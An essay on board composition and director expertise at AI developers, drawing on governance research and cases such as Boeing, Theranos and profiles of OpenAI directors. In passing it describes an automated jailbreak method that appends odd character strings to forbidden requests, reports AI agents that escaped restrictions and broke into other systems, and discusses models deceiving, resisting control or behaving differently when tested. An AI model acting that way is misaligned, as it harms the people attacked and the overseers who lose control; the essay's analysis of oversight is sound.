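### When companies had to add outsiders

Companies often appoint outside directors because their results are poor, which makes it hard to measure the effect of the directors themselves. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) addresses this problem by studying the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron scandal and made fully independent audit committees compulsory. Companies that already complied did not have to change, while the others had to bring in outsiders whether or not they wanted them. If the two groups' results then diverged, the new directors were the likely cause.

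A 2007 draft by Duchin and colleagues covers 2,897 American companies between 1996 and 2005. In 2000, 36% of the companies did not yet meet the new standard. By 2005, those companies had raised their share of independent directors by about 11 percentage points more than the rest. The researchers treated a company as hard for outsiders to understand if few stock analysts followed it, or if the analysts' profit forecasts differed or turned out wrong.

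On average, adding outsiders neither helped nor hurt, because two large and opposite effects offset each other. The table gives the draft's estimates for a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of independent directors. Return on assets is profit as a percentage of what the company owns, and Tobin's Q compares the company's market value with the value of its assets in the accounts.

| Information cost | Return on assets | Tobin's Q | Share returns, 2000–2005 |
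|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.9 points higher | 19% higher | 88 points higher |
| High | 3.9 points lower | 31% lower | 69 points lower |

Ten percentage points is one seat on a board of ten, and one more outsider seems unlikely to do so much good or harm. The direction of the effects is more credible than their size, and the version published in 2010 reports the same pattern. The average effect is also disputed. In *Changes in Corporate Governance*, Tosun studied American companies from 1998 to 2009 and found that return on assets and sales growth fell at those that had to make their boards more independent.

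These results carry over to AI safety only in part, because a director who rightly delays a dangerous model may also lower profits. But in safety decisions, as in commercial ones, directors who can't tell good plans from bad ones will block some of the good ones and approve some of the bad.

Information cost also varies by subject within a single company. Now that Anthropic's shares trade, analysts may soon forecast its profits quite accurately, and the company would then count as easy for outsiders to understand on the researchers' measure. But the analysts still wouldn't know whether its next model was safe.

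### When directors know the industry

Neither study looked at what the new directors knew. Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, examined directors' industry experience at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, between 2000 and 2007. On average, only about a quarter of a company's independent directors had worked in its industry. Wang and colleagues considered whether directors with that experience might be better at spotting trouble, or softer on managers whose friends and problems they shared.

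The evidence favoured the first possibility. Companies with more industry veterans on the audit committee had smaller unexplained gaps between reported profits and cash, which can be a sign that managers are manipulating the accounts. They were also less likely to deliberately misreport their finances. Veterans elsewhere on the board made no clear difference to the accounts. But chief executives received less excess pay when more veterans sat on the pay committee, and were more likely to lose their jobs after poor results when the whole board had more veterans.

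Companies that want veterans may differ from others in ways that also keep accounts honest. The result held when Wang and colleagues addressed this by using the number of companies in related but not directly competing industries near each headquarters, which affects how many veterans are available locally. Veterans helped most at companies that outsiders knew least about, and in industries whose companies were very similar. Recent experience helped more than old experience.

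All of this should encourage an AI developer that wants experts, because outsiders know little about it, its competitors work in much the same way, and it could seat its experts on the committee that reads the safety reports. The emphasis on recent experience is less encouraging, because knowledge of AI models goes out of date within a few years. Economists also disagree about director expertise in general. In *Board Structure, Director Expertise, and Advisory Role of Outside Directors*, a summary of research with three colleagues, Kang calls the evidence on expertise and performance "mixed", largely because companies choose their own boards.

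Citigroup reportedly had no independent director with extensive banking experience before it wrote off enormous sums on mortgages in the financial crisis, and it promised afterwards to recruit some. The banks that the American government bailed out had more independent boards than those it did not, so independence alone did not protect them.

But knowledgeable directors did not reliably protect banks either. Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson, in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. These banks did slightly better than others during the boom and much worse in the crash. The researchers found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would not challenge them, and think the experts backed risks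 that looked good for shareholders at the time. Nuno Fernandes and Eliezer Fich, however, found that banks whose outside directors had more financial experience did better during the crisis, so the question is still open.

If Minton and colleagues are right, directors who know AI well may lead a company to take more risks. A bank's shareholders keep the profits from a gamble that succeeds, while depositors, lenders and taxpayers carry part of the loss from one that fails. An AI developer's shareholders are in a similar position, since they profit from its models while other people may suffer much of the harm. Expertise makes directors better at pursuing whatever goal they already have, so one who knows AI thoroughly and wants the share price to rise may support an early release more confidently than a nervous layman would.

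Experts can also make the same mistake. Before 2008, many mortgage specialists assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole United States at once. AI researchers who trained in the same few laboratories may also share assumptions, for example that the usual tests would reveal a dangerous ability, or that a weakness must be tolerable if every company's models have it. A director from outside the field is more likely to question these beliefs.

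### The chief executive chooses what to tell

A board's knowledge also depends on how much the chief executive is willing to share. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005; final version 2007) models that choice mathematically. In the model, the chief executive knows something about the company's options that the directors don't. If he tells them, he benefits from better advice, but they also become better at overruling him, which he dislikes because he values control. A more independent board monitors him harder, so he has more to lose by informing it.

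A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the chief executive values control at 10, and the board's advice adds 2 if he has informed them and is still in control. With a friendly board, sharing what he knows raises the chance that the directors overrule him from 10% to 20%. He expects to gain 1.6 from better advice (an 80% chance of 2) and lose 1 from the extra risk (10% of 10), so he tells them. With a tough board, sharing raises the chance from 30% to 60%. He now expects to gain 0.8 and lose 3, so he says nothing. The tough board overrules him more often than the friendly one, but without the information he has withheld.

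Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can be better off with a somewhat friendly board. This does not apply to people outside the company, who gain nothing if a friendly board hears about a danger and approves the release anyway.

Adams and Ferreira argue that a board may find it hard to punish a chief executive who withholds information, because directors spend little time in the company and may not know what information they need. A director who has tested AI models does know, and if the report on a new model leaves out a test that every serious developer runs, she will notice and ask about it. Expertise therefore makes it riskier for the chief executive to keep quiet, so the board can be tougher. Employees who can reach the directors in confidence and testers from outside the company have a similar effect, because they make the board less dependent on the chief executive, whom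 Adams and Ferreira's model assumes to be its crucial source of information. OpenAI's directors depended on their chief executive for information in 2023 until Ilya Sutskever began talking to them.

Another remedy is to have different people advise and monitor the chief executive. Many German companies have a supervisory board separate from the management board, and Adams and Ferreira show that under this arrangement a chief executive no longer has a reason to withhold information from his advisers. But he would then have the least reason to share it with the people who monitor him.

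### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor sent wrong readings to a flight-control program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. MCAS relied on that one sensor, and Boeing had left the program out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing's shareholders sued its directors, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery let their main claim go ahead. As in the Blue Bell case, she had to take the allegations as true. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for aircraft safety, did not discuss it regularly, and had no system for hearing employees' safety concerns. Its audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. After the first crash, the directors accepted chief executive Dennis Muilenburg's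 assurances that the plane was safe and put off their own investigation. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, so no court decided whether the directors had failed in their duty. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

Boeing's board included people who knew about planes when the crashes happened. Muilenburg was an aerospace engineer, one outside director had run an airline, another had run General Electric's aircraft engine business, and a third was a retired admiral. But the board seems to have lacked both a director who had made a career of aircraft safety and a committee responsible for asking about it.

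A director who specialized in aircraft safety would have wanted to know what MCAS did when its sensor failed. A persistent layman would not have known to ask that, but he could have asked why an almost new plane had crashed and insisted on hearing the answer from the engineers. Boeing's case is therefore at least as strong an argument for choosing directors with oversight skill as for choosing experts. In 2019 the company created a permanent safety committee and made safety experience one of its criteria for choosing directors.

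### The knowledge an AI board needs

Expertise in AI covers only part of what an AI developer's directors have to judge. The table lists five subjects and the outside directors whose careers best fit them, though the matches involve some judgement. It leaves out people such as Bret Taylor and Reed Hastings, who know how to build a technology company.

| Subject | A question it helps a director ask | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic |
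|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing models | Did the testers try hard enough to make the model misbehave? | Kolter, Christiano | None |
| Security | Could a foreign government steal the model? | Nakasone | None |
| Safety-critical industries | Who can stop the release, and on what evidence? | Desmond-Hellmann | Narasimhan |
| Finance and audit | Do the company's debts push it to release early? | Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince | Liddell, Razavi |
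| Law | Would this release break a promise to a regulator? | Seligman | None |

OpenAI's board appears to cover more areas of expertise, partly because it is larger, but a claim to cover an area can still mean little. When Adebayo Ogunlesi joined in January 2025, OpenAI described its board as having depth in technical matters, AI safety, cybersecurity, regulation, economics, nonprofits and governance, according to Xinhua's *Adebayo Ogunlesi joins OpenAI's Board of Directors* (2025). Its AI safety expertise came from one professor.

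If a board has only one expert on a subject, the other directors can do little except defer to him. They can't tell when he is mistaken, and they have nobody to turn to when he is away or has a conflict of interest. With two experts, the others can watch for disagreement. A layman who hears two specialists argue about a test learns that the result is uncertain, even if he can't follow the argument.

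### Reading one line of a system card

Developers publish a system card with many of their models, which describes the tests they ran and what they concluded. Suppose a developer concludes in a draft card that the risk of the model helping an amateur make a biological weapon is low. A director voting on the release would need to ask several questions about that conclusion.

She should first ask which version of the model was tested. Developers often test an early version and then keep training it, so the model on sale may be more capable than the one tested. She should also ask whether the safeguards were switched off. If they were on, a low score may mean only that the model refused to answer, and someone may later find a way around the refusals.

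The director should also ask how hard the testers tried. Testers can simply put questions to a model, or they can give it tools, let it try many times and train it further on biology. Only the more thorough methods show what a determined person could get out of it. The director should then ask what "low" means. The testers might have compared amateurs who used the model with amateurs who used a search engine, or merely decided that the answers looked unhelpful.

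The number of attempts matters too. Suppose testers tried 300 times to get past the safeguards and failed every time. If the true chance of success were 1% per attempt, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 300 attempts failed, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. So the test makes a rate above 1% unlikely but gives little evidence about lower rates. At 0.5%, someone who tried 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

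She should also ask whether the model could tell it was being tested, since it might behave differently outside a test. She should find out who wrote the line and whether any of the testers objected to it.

A former audit chair would think of some of these questions unprompted, especially those about versions and objections. Vas Narasimhan, who has spent years on drug trials, would ask about the comparison group and the number of attempts. Anyone could read the rest from a briefing note. Judging the answers is harder. Management might reply that it trained the model on biology for two more weeks and its score hardly moved. That would sound thorough to a layman, but someone who has run such tests would want to know whether the score was already too near the maximum to rise much, and whether the extra training used the right material.

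### Zico Kolter

OpenAI's board lost its only AI researcher when Sutskever left it in November 2023. It had none for almost nine months, until OpenAI (2024) announced on 8 August that Zico Kolter was joining. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI called him an "invaluable technical director".

Kolter's research suits the job unusually well. He developed the first methods for training neural networks with a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input will not fool them. In 2023 his team wrote a program that automatically searched for ways around chatbots' safeguards. It generated odd strings of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, often made the chatbot comply. He had publicly shown how to defeat the kind of protection OpenAI relied on, so a report that the safeguards had passed would not easily satisfy him.

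Kolter joined the board's safety committee at once and later became its chair. He also had ties to the industry, as a former chief data scientist at C3.ai, which sells AI software to companies, and as chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up. AI developers are natural customers for Gray Swan, so Kolter was joining the board of a possible customer and would learn how it tested its models. This conflict was real but modest, and he could step aside from any decision about hiring Gray Swan.

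Outsiders can't easily tell what difference he has made. By September 2026 he had made no public comment on the AI agents that had escaped their restrictions and broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI had not answered the news site TechCrunch's request for his views, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*. Directors don't usually comment publicly, and Helen Toner's experience shows the risks of doing so. But his silence means the public has to trust his work without being able to judge it, much as a board without experts has to trust management's.

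### Paul Christiano

The OpenAI Foundation announced Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining both of OpenAI's boards, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is a director of the Foundation only and, like Kolter, attends the Group's board as a non-voting observer. He also joined Kolter on the safety committee.

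Paul Christiano has worked on AI at a company, a nonprofit and a government agency. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards those they prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and in 2023 became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He left the trust in April 2024 to join the American government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. There he worked on testing the most advanced models, including for abilities that matter to national security.

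Christiano (2026) published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on the day his appointment was announced. He wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", which he put at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He added that these figures expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

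Christiano's argument starts from the prospect that AI systems will soon do AI research without human help. OpenAI had predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Better systems would then do better research, which would produce still better systems. He thinks this loop might bring more progress in methods within six months than the field has made in nearly a decade. Meanwhile, developers train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, which could teach them to deceive people and resist control. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical. If developers built far more capable systems without solving the problem, he expects that people would permanently lose control of them and that most people could die.

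Christiano wrote that he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", for instance by improving its safeguards, sharing evidence and slowing down where necessary. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also said that people should judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can check, which is a useful standard for his own appointment too.

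Few if any other large companies seem to have recruited a director who gave such high odds of their industry causing a disaster. The appointment largely answers Rosie Campbell's complaint that the directors who came after 2023 lacked safety experience, and it also helped OpenAI's reputation at a bad moment. If he is ignored and resigns, it would damage OpenAI far more than the resignation of a little-known professor.

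Christiano also posted the statement on the forum LessWrong as *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. One commenter, a safety researcher who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, called the news sad and disappointing. He argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety field, and that by joining OpenAI Christiano was in effect agreeing not to speak honestly about it. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some people to join powerful institutions and give up speaking out publicly, while others stayed outside and continued to do so.

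Christiano's critics could point to his exit agreement with OpenAI. When he left in 2021, he signed the company's standard agreement, which included a promise not to disparage it, and he did not say so publicly until commenters asked. He therefore spent part of his time at the Alignment Research Center and on Anthropic's trust under that promise, though he disputes the critics' reading of the agreement's terms. He said he held no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and holds none now. The commenter who had pressed him found his explanation reasonable. It would have been better if he had disclosed the agreement without being asked, since people relied on him as an independent judge of AI companies.

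He has kept his government job as a senior technical adviser. According to the Foundation, he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. This broad recusal is sensible, because a director of OpenAI should not test its rivals' unreleased models for the state. The announcement includes no similar rule for his work on the board, where he might have to vote on how OpenAI should deal with his government employer. Cadena 3 doubted that the recusals would calm wider worries about the industry's influence over policy.

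### Do Anthropic's trustees need an AI expert?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had less AI expertise since Christiano left. Mowshowitz criticizes it for resembling a governance body more than a safety body, which is a fair description but may not be a fault.

Anthropic could make a good case for generalist trustees. Its trustees choose directors and don't approve models, so they need judgement of character and knowledge of institutions. Ben Bernanke and Richard Fontaine have plenty of both. Anthropic's founders include several AI researchers, so the company isn't short of technical knowledge, and trustees from other fields may question what the founders take for granted.

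Christopher Stubbs is the best example of that argument. He helped make the surprising discovery that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Kahn notes that he was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024 and belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the American government on defence and technology. Its members often have to judge technical claims outside their own specialities for officials who cannot do so themselves. Neil Shah, who chairs the trust, stressed Stubbs's experience of leading large scientific projects across universities, government and national laboratories. Stubbs may be as well prepared to learn about AI testing as anyone who hasn't done it.

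The case against is stronger, though. Trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about the risks of AI, so they need to understand those risks. They also need some knowledge to choose good directors, because someone who can't judge a safety test will struggle to tell which candidates can. Anthropic announced all the directors chosen by the trust after Christiano had left the trust, and none of them is an AI researcher. The founders' knowledge doesn't make up for this, because they are the ones being supervised.

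The gap could also matter more over time. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and the company's core business plan is to have AI systems improve AI systems. If so, people with no background in AI safety may one day have the final say over the process that Christiano fears most. Most of the trustees can be generalists, but not all of them should be. The trustees could give their vacant seat to a safety researcher.

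### Why there are so few candidates

Independent directors with AI expertise are hard to find because nearly everyone who understands the most advanced models has some tie to the industry, as both of OpenAI's experts did before they joined its board.

Few of the thousands of AI researchers at universities have seen how a leading developer trains and tests a model before release, because companies keep these details secret. Retired employees have seen it, but they often still own shares, and their knowledge goes out of date. If a company makes former employees wait until they have no ties to it before they join the board, the industry may have moved on by two or three generations of models. Christiano's five years away from OpenAI would have been a serious weakness if his government work had not kept him up to date.

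Every appointment from so small a pool also takes an expert away from other work. When Christiano became the second expert on OpenAI's safety committee, he recused himself from evaluating advanced models, which was part of his job in the American government.

A board could instead employ experts who have no vote. One LessWrong commenter asked whether OpenAI's nonprofit board could employ its own safety researchers, who would not work for the business. A small staff could rerun the most important tests, which no director has time to do, and explain the results to directors who are lawyers or bankers. The directors would have to choose the staff themselves, pay them from a budget that management did not control, and guarantee them access to the models. The board would also need at least one member who could judge whether the staff were competent.

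## What do famous and politically connected directors add, and what do they cost?

Few independent people understand advanced AI, so developers fill most of their outside seats with people known for something else, some of them famous. A former minister can reach officials and knows how governments make decisions. A well-known name reassures investors and customers. People who spent decades building a reputation also have a strong reason to avoid disgrace, which may make them careful.

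Political prominence also has drawbacks. Prominent people are usually busy, and they may defer to a founder on a subject they never studied. Other directors may hesitate to contradict them. Their political connections lose value when another party takes power, and their private scandals become the company's problem. The most serious drawback is that outsiders may take a famous name as evidence that somebody competent has checked the company, and then not check it themselves.

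Economists have measured some of these effects, mostly at ordinary listed companies and mostly through share prices.

### What an event study measures

An event study measures how investors react to a piece of news. Suppose a company's shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. On the day the company announces a new director, the market rises 1% and the shares rise 1.7%. Researchers call the extra 0.5% the abnormal return and attribute it to the announcement. Other news may also have moved the shares that day, so they average the abnormal returns of many announcements, and the effects of unrelated news mostly cancel out.

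The average reflects how investors expected the appointments to affect profits. Investors can be wrong, and they may welcome a director for reasons unrelated to oversight. If a former official could persuade a regulator to drop an investigation, the shares would rise, though people outside the company might be worse off.

### What political connections are worth

Goldman, Rocholl and So (2009), in *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?*, classified S&P 500 companies as Republican or Democratic by their directors' political connections. Share prices showed a positive abnormal return when a company nominated a politically connected director. After the Republicans won the 2000 presidential election, companies with Republican connections gained value and those with Democratic connections lost it. Nominating connected directors brought gains whichever party was in power, and "irrespective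 of whether they have relevant expertise in that field", according to PLANSPONSOR, a news site for pension managers. Investors apparently valued the connections themselves.

Political connections can make companies money through government contracts. After the Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994, companies whose boards had ties to the Republicans received many more contracts, and those with ties to the Democrats received many fewer, according to *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013).

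A company can lose this advantage suddenly without doing anything wrong. In May 2001 Senator Jim Jeffords left the Republican Party, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate. Jayachandran (2004) calculated in *The Jeffords Effect* that large companies lost 0.8% of their market value that week for every $250,000 they had given the Republicans in the previous election cycle. She studied donations rather than directors, but a director's friendships in one party presumably also lose value when that party loses power.

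Companies seem to choose former officials with this in mind. *Former government officials as outside directors* (Lester, Hillman and colleagues, 2008) examined which officials got board seats between 1988 and 2003, but not how well they did the job. Other things being equal, former cabinet officers were more than twice as likely as former senators to become directors, and more than five times as likely as former members of the House of Representatives. When the other party held the White House and both houses of Congress, a former official's chance of getting a seat fell by about 30%, according to Tulane University's *Company Boards Cool to Bush Administrators*. If companies mainly wanted judgement or knowledge of how government works, an election would not make much difference, because former officials keep both. Albert Cannella, one of the researchers, also suggested that some seats may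 reward past favours, but said he could not prove it.

Other evidence is less favourable to former officials. *Do Outside Directors with Government Experience Create Value?* (Kang and Zhang, 2018) covers more than 20,000 appointments of outside directors at American listed companies between 1990 and 2007. The share of companies with a former official on the board rose from 31% to 55% in that time. When a company appointed one, its shares fell by an average of 0.56% relative to the market over three days. Companies with former officials as directors also earned lower profits, and investors reacted worse to their mergers. The officials were more likely than other outside directors to have poor attendance at board meetings, especially if they sat on several boards or had social ties to the chief executive.

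The two studies counted different people, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict that of Goldman and colleagues. Kang and Zhang counted anyone who had worked for a government agency, and the harm they found largely disappeared if the former officials had political connections. It also faded at companies that sold a lot to the government or worked in regulated industries. So a government career alone seems to add little for shareholders, while useful connections can benefit them. In China, where officials used to sit on many company boards, the share prices of affected companies rose on average after the government banned the practice, according to *Politically connected boards, value or cost*.

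AI developers sell to governments and increasingly need their permission or goodwill, so their shareholders are probably among those who benefit from well-connected directors. This benefit is not evidence of better oversight. Kang and Zhang found that mergers by companies with former officials on the board were less likely to face an antitrust challenge. A director who similarly made regulators less likely to challenge an AI model would remove an outside check on the company. Attendance is the closest Kang and Zhang come to measuring oversight, and former officials had worse attendance on average, though not much worse at companies that dealt heavily with the government.

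Kang and Zhang also mention the insurer AIG. In 2005 Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, complained that AIG's board had too many former officials, including a former ambassador to the United Nations and a former defence secretary, and too few people who understood insurance. In 2008 the American government had to rescue AIG from enormous losses on financial contracts. Banks with more knowledgeable boards also failed that year, so the complaint may have been right even if the board's makeup didn't cause AIG's collapse.

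### Celebrities

Companies also appoint athletes, generals and television personalities. *Reaching for the stars* (Ferris, Kim, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2011) examined more than 700 celebrity appointments between 1985 and 2006. It compared each with the appointment of a little-known director in the same year, at a company of similar size in a related industry. The celebrities' companies had positive abnormal returns when the appointments were announced, and their shares did well over the next one, two and three years.

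Ferris and colleagues explain this by visibility. People can only buy shares in companies they have heard of, so a famous director brings in new buyers and raises the price, even if the celebrity does nothing on the board. The long-run results have a weakness, because the researchers measured the directors' fame by counting Google results in March 2008. Dick Cheney, for example, counts as a former vice president who joined Procter & Gamble's board in 1993, although he did not become vice president until 2001. Some other directors may have become better known because their companies did well.

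Stephen Ferris said in *The Human Victory Cigar* (2010), a Wall Street Journal article, that he and his colleagues had not yet studied how active celebrities were as directors. He also wondered what would happen if a company whose board met three times a year appointed a former president: "Are other directors more reticent about speaking up at meetings?" For a company that builds advanced AI, such reticence matters far more than the share price. A lesser-known director who doubts a safety test may keep quiet if the most famous person on the board has just called it impressive.

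### Directors with too many jobs

Famous people are invited onto more boards, and each seat they accept leaves less time for the others. In *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, Fich and Shivdasani (2006) studied 508 of the largest American industrial companies between 1989 and 1995. They called a director busy if they sat on three or more boards, and a board busy if at least half of its outside directors were busy. In their 2004 draft, about a fifth of the boards were busy. Active and retired politicians were more likely than other new directors to be busy.

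Companies with busy boards were slightly less profitable, and investors valued them a little lower relative to their assets. The difference in chief executive turnover was larger. Fich and Shivdasani estimated that if a company's profitability fell by half relative to its industry, the chief executive's chance of losing the job rose by 6.9 percentage points when the board was mostly independent and its outside directors were not busy. When a mostly independent board was busy, the chance rose by only 1.5 points, which was too small to distinguish from no change. This result applies to AI companies better than most research on share prices does, because directors who lack the time to confront a chief executive about profits will probably also lack the time to do so about safety.

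Elaine Chao sat on six boards when George W. Bush chose her as labor secretary in the winter of 2000–2001. Shares in all six companies rose, by an average of 3.8% over two days, on the news that she would have to leave. Investors may have been glad to lose a busy director, or they may have expected the companies to benefit from having a former director in the cabinet. Fich and Shivdasani acknowledge both explanations in their draft, but a single event isn't enough to show how much each contributed.

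Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2013), in *Are busy boards detrimental?*, found that busy directors, who sit on several boards, added value at companies that had recently listed their shares, probably because such companies need experienced advisers more than they need monitors. The benefit was smallest at the largest, most established companies. Anthropic is both newly listed and one of the most valuable companies in the world, so it is hard to say which result applies. A director who gives good advice on investor relations also may not be a good check on management.

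### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that its device could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. By 2014 investors valued the company at about $9 billion, and its directors included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger; a former defence secretary, William Perry; a former senator, Sam Nunn; a retired admiral, Gary Roughead; and a retired Marine general, James Mattis. Richard Kovacevich had run the bank Wells Fargo, and Riley Bechtel chaired a large engineering company. Bill Frist, another former senator, had been a heart surgeon, and William Foege was an epidemiologist who had led the Centers for Disease Control.

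The board's most important task was to judge whether the blood tests were accurate. None of these directors had made a career of running a diagnostic laboratory, and the two doctors' experience was in surgery and public health. Someone who knew the field would have asked to compare the device's results with those of an ordinary laboratory machine, using blood from the same patients. The directors also had to judge the company's finances, which required no laboratory expertise. Holmes told investors that Theranos would take in more than $100 million in 2014, but it took in little more than $100,000. The company had also gone for years without a chief financial officer, which alone would have alarmed a former audit chair.

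The famous directors were very useful for raising money. Kissinger asked his lawyer, Daniel Mosley, to look at the company. Mosley invested in it himself and introduced it to several of the richest families in America, including the Waltons, who own much of Walmart, and those families invested hundreds of millions of dollars. Investors could reasonably have assumed that former secretaries of state and defense had checked the company before joining its board. The directors, in turn, could take reassurance from how much money sophisticated investors had committed.

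Shultz's grandson Tyler worked at Theranos and concluded that it was ignoring failed quality checks. He complained to Holmes, resigned in 2014 and told his grandfather, who believed Holmes. In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos ran only a small share of its tests on its own device. The public learned that month that the company had moved most of the elder statesmen to an advisory board of counsellors. The new board consisted of Holmes, her deputy Sunny Balwani, Bechtel, Mattis and the company's lawyer, David Boies. Federal inspectors later found that the laboratory had put patients in danger, and Theranos cancelled two years of results from its device. Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022.

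Writers on boards cite Theranos because it failed, so it cannot show how often famous directors miss a fraud. Ferris and colleagues' list of celebrity directors includes Shultz's appointment to Gilead Sciences in 1996 and Nunn's to Dell in 1999. Gilead became one of the world's most successful drug companies, but nobody cites its board as a lesson about elderly statesmen, and there are probably many similar companies.

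The Theranos case is also not evidence that experts would have done better. By the end of 2013 Holmes held more than 99% of the votes, and Shultz later testified that the directors did not bother to vote because she would decide anyway. An earlier, much less famous board had more power but did not use it well. Its chairman in 2008 was Donald Lucas, the venture capitalist whose gifts to Stanford troubled the judge in the Oracle case. That year the board decided to replace Holmes after employees told the directors that she had exaggerated the company's prospects, but she talked them out of it in one meeting.

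Still, the Theranos case shows how an endorsement can replace scrutiny, and an AI developer could benefit from the same effect. The public can at least try an AI model once the developer releases it, whereas Theranos kept its device away from independent scientists. But outsiders know much less about models that developers use only internally, so they have to rely more on the people who vouch for those models.

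### Six appointments at AI companies

The table lists separately how each person could help oversee the company and how they could help its relations with governments and investors. The Meta dates are those on which the company announced the appointments.

| Person | Role | Use in oversight | Use with governments or investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Summers | OpenAI director, November 2023 to November 2025 | Economics, experience of running large institutions | Contacts in Washington and on Wall Street |
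| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI director since June 2024 | Knowledge of how states attack computer networks | Standing with the armed forces and intelligence agencies |
| Dana White | Meta director since January 2025 | Experience of building a media business | Friendship with Donald Trump |
| Dina Powell McCormick | Meta director from April to December 2025 | Finance | Service in Trump's first White House, contacts with foreign governments |
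| Chris Liddell | Anthropic director since February 2026 | Finance and accounting | Service in Trump's first White House |
| Ben Bernanke | Anthropic trustee since July 2026 | Economics, experience of supervising banks | The confidence of investors and central bankers |

#### Summers and Nakasone at OpenAI

Summers joined OpenAI's board through the negotiations that ended the 2023 crisis. *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted him for his deep ties to Wall Street and Washington. He and Bret Taylor then oversaw the review of Altman's dismissal. That task required skill in oversight but no knowledge of AI, and he had questioned powerful people for much of his career. The Decoder describes him as one of the few people directly involved in OpenAI's key decisions about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people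 at most kinds of work, but no public record shows what he argued for.

In November 2025 a House of Representatives committee released more than 20,000 documents from the estate of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. They included dozens of messages between Epstein and Larry Summers, some written after Epstein had pleaded guilty to prostitution charges. Nobody has accused Summers of taking part in Epstein's crimes, according to CBS News' *Larry Summers resigning from Harvard University over Jeffrey Epstein ties*. On 17 November Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" and would step back from public commitments. Two days later he resigned from OpenAI's board.

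*Larry Summers abandona Harvard e retira-se da vida pública*, in the Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias, called Summers OpenAI's bridge to regulators in Washington and criticised the company for choosing him when his links to Epstein were already public. That criticism is fair, though the two sides had only days to agree on new directors in 2023. The article also mentions a worry that his departure could strengthen Altman's position. Summers left three weeks after the restructuring of October 2025, when the attorneys general and investors were watching the board closely. At the time he was also a Harvard professor, chaired one think tank, was a fellow at another, and worked for Bloomberg's television channel. Fich and Shivdasani counted only seats on listed companies' boards, so none of these roles would have made him busy by their measure.

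Nakasone, a retired general, led the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and the US military's Cyber Command until early 2024. When OpenAI appointed him that June, it said he would help it understand how AI could improve cybersecurity. He is one of the few people who combine political prominence with expertise that an AI developer's board badly needs, because he knows from experience how a foreign intelligence service would try to steal a model. His knowledge became more relevant when OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems.

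His critics worried that he might help the government obtain OpenAI users' data. Edward Snowden, who in 2013 revealed how much data the agency collected, called the appointment a betrayal of everyone's rights and told people never to trust OpenAI. Nakasone had confirmed in a letter to a senator that the agency bought commercial records of Americans' internet use while he was in charge. OpenAI stores the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people. There is no evidence that he has helped the government obtain any of them, but a board that includes him needs other members who will argue for users' privacy.

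#### White and Powell McCormick at Meta

Meta announced White's appointment on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office. White runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship, a martial arts business, and had introduced Trump at the Republican convention the previous summer. Mark Zuckerberg praised him for building one of the world's most valuable sports businesses, and said that White and two other new directors would help Meta with AI and wearable devices. Some employees objected on an internal forum, partly because a video had shown White slapping his wife at a New Year's party. He had apologised for the slap.

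White knows how to attract a huge audience, which is useful to a social media company. But he seems to have little to add to a discussion of whether a model is safe, and he could not stop a release because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

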